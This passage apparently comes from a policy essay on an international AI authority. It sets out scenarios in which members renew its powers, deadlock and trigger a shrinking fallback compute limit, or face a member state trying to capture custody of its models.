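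Ten members can also call a meeting within sixty days if a model shows an ability on an agreed list. That meeting can change the training limit by a simple majority, but it cannot end the mandate.

The fallback lowers the computing limit over time because a fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit frozen in April 2036 would by April 2040 allow a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing (3^4) in April 2036.

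Suppose first that the renewal succeeds. The reviewers report in October 2031 that inspectors have visited every large data centre except two, both in one country. Members make that country's access to the project's models depend on two more visits, which it allows in January. On 1 April 2032 they renew the powers by 31 votes to 9. The new term runs until 31 March 2038, and the next vote is due on 1 April 2034.

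Now suppose the members are deadlocked. The vote in April 2032 is 22 to 18 in favor of renewal, two votes short of the threshold. The 18 opponents want cheaper access to AI models and see the vote as their best chance to get it. The authority keeps all its powers for four more years, so the supporters have no reason to rush. They make a modest offer in 2033 and a better one in 2034, but three more votes fail and the powers expire in March 2036.

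When inspectors return to the same data centres in April, they can report a breach but can no longer switch anything off. The training limit falls immediately to a third of its old level, then to a ninth in 2037 and a twenty-seventh in 2038. By then it restricts ordinary commercial models, including those that the eighteen wanted to buy more cheaply. Both sides now dislike the fallback, so they have good reason to agree on something else.

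This depends on governments obeying a limit that the authority can't enforce. If one large state ignored it, the others would have to either punish that state themselves or give up the limit, though they would at least have inspectors' reports to help them decide.

In the last version, a member state tries to capture the authority. The renewal passes in 2032, and by 2034 this state hosts half of the authority's approved computing. It offers cheap AI to any government that will help it take custody of the models. On 1 April 2034 it wins 29 votes for this, three short of the 32 it needs. It then persuades twelve allies to vote with it against the ordinary renewal, and those thirteen votes are enough to block the renewal. The authority's existing powers last another four years, so the other members can refuse the state's terms without losing the authority.

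That August the state shuts out the inspectors. The founding members refuse the next three-month unlock, so the models stop working on 1 October unless the state has already copied them. Even then, the others can cut off its chip supply and close their markets to it. Those measures could work in 2034 if the state still depended on foreign factories. If its AI had already made it self-sufficient, neither the failed vote nor the expiry date in 2038 would give them any way to stop it.
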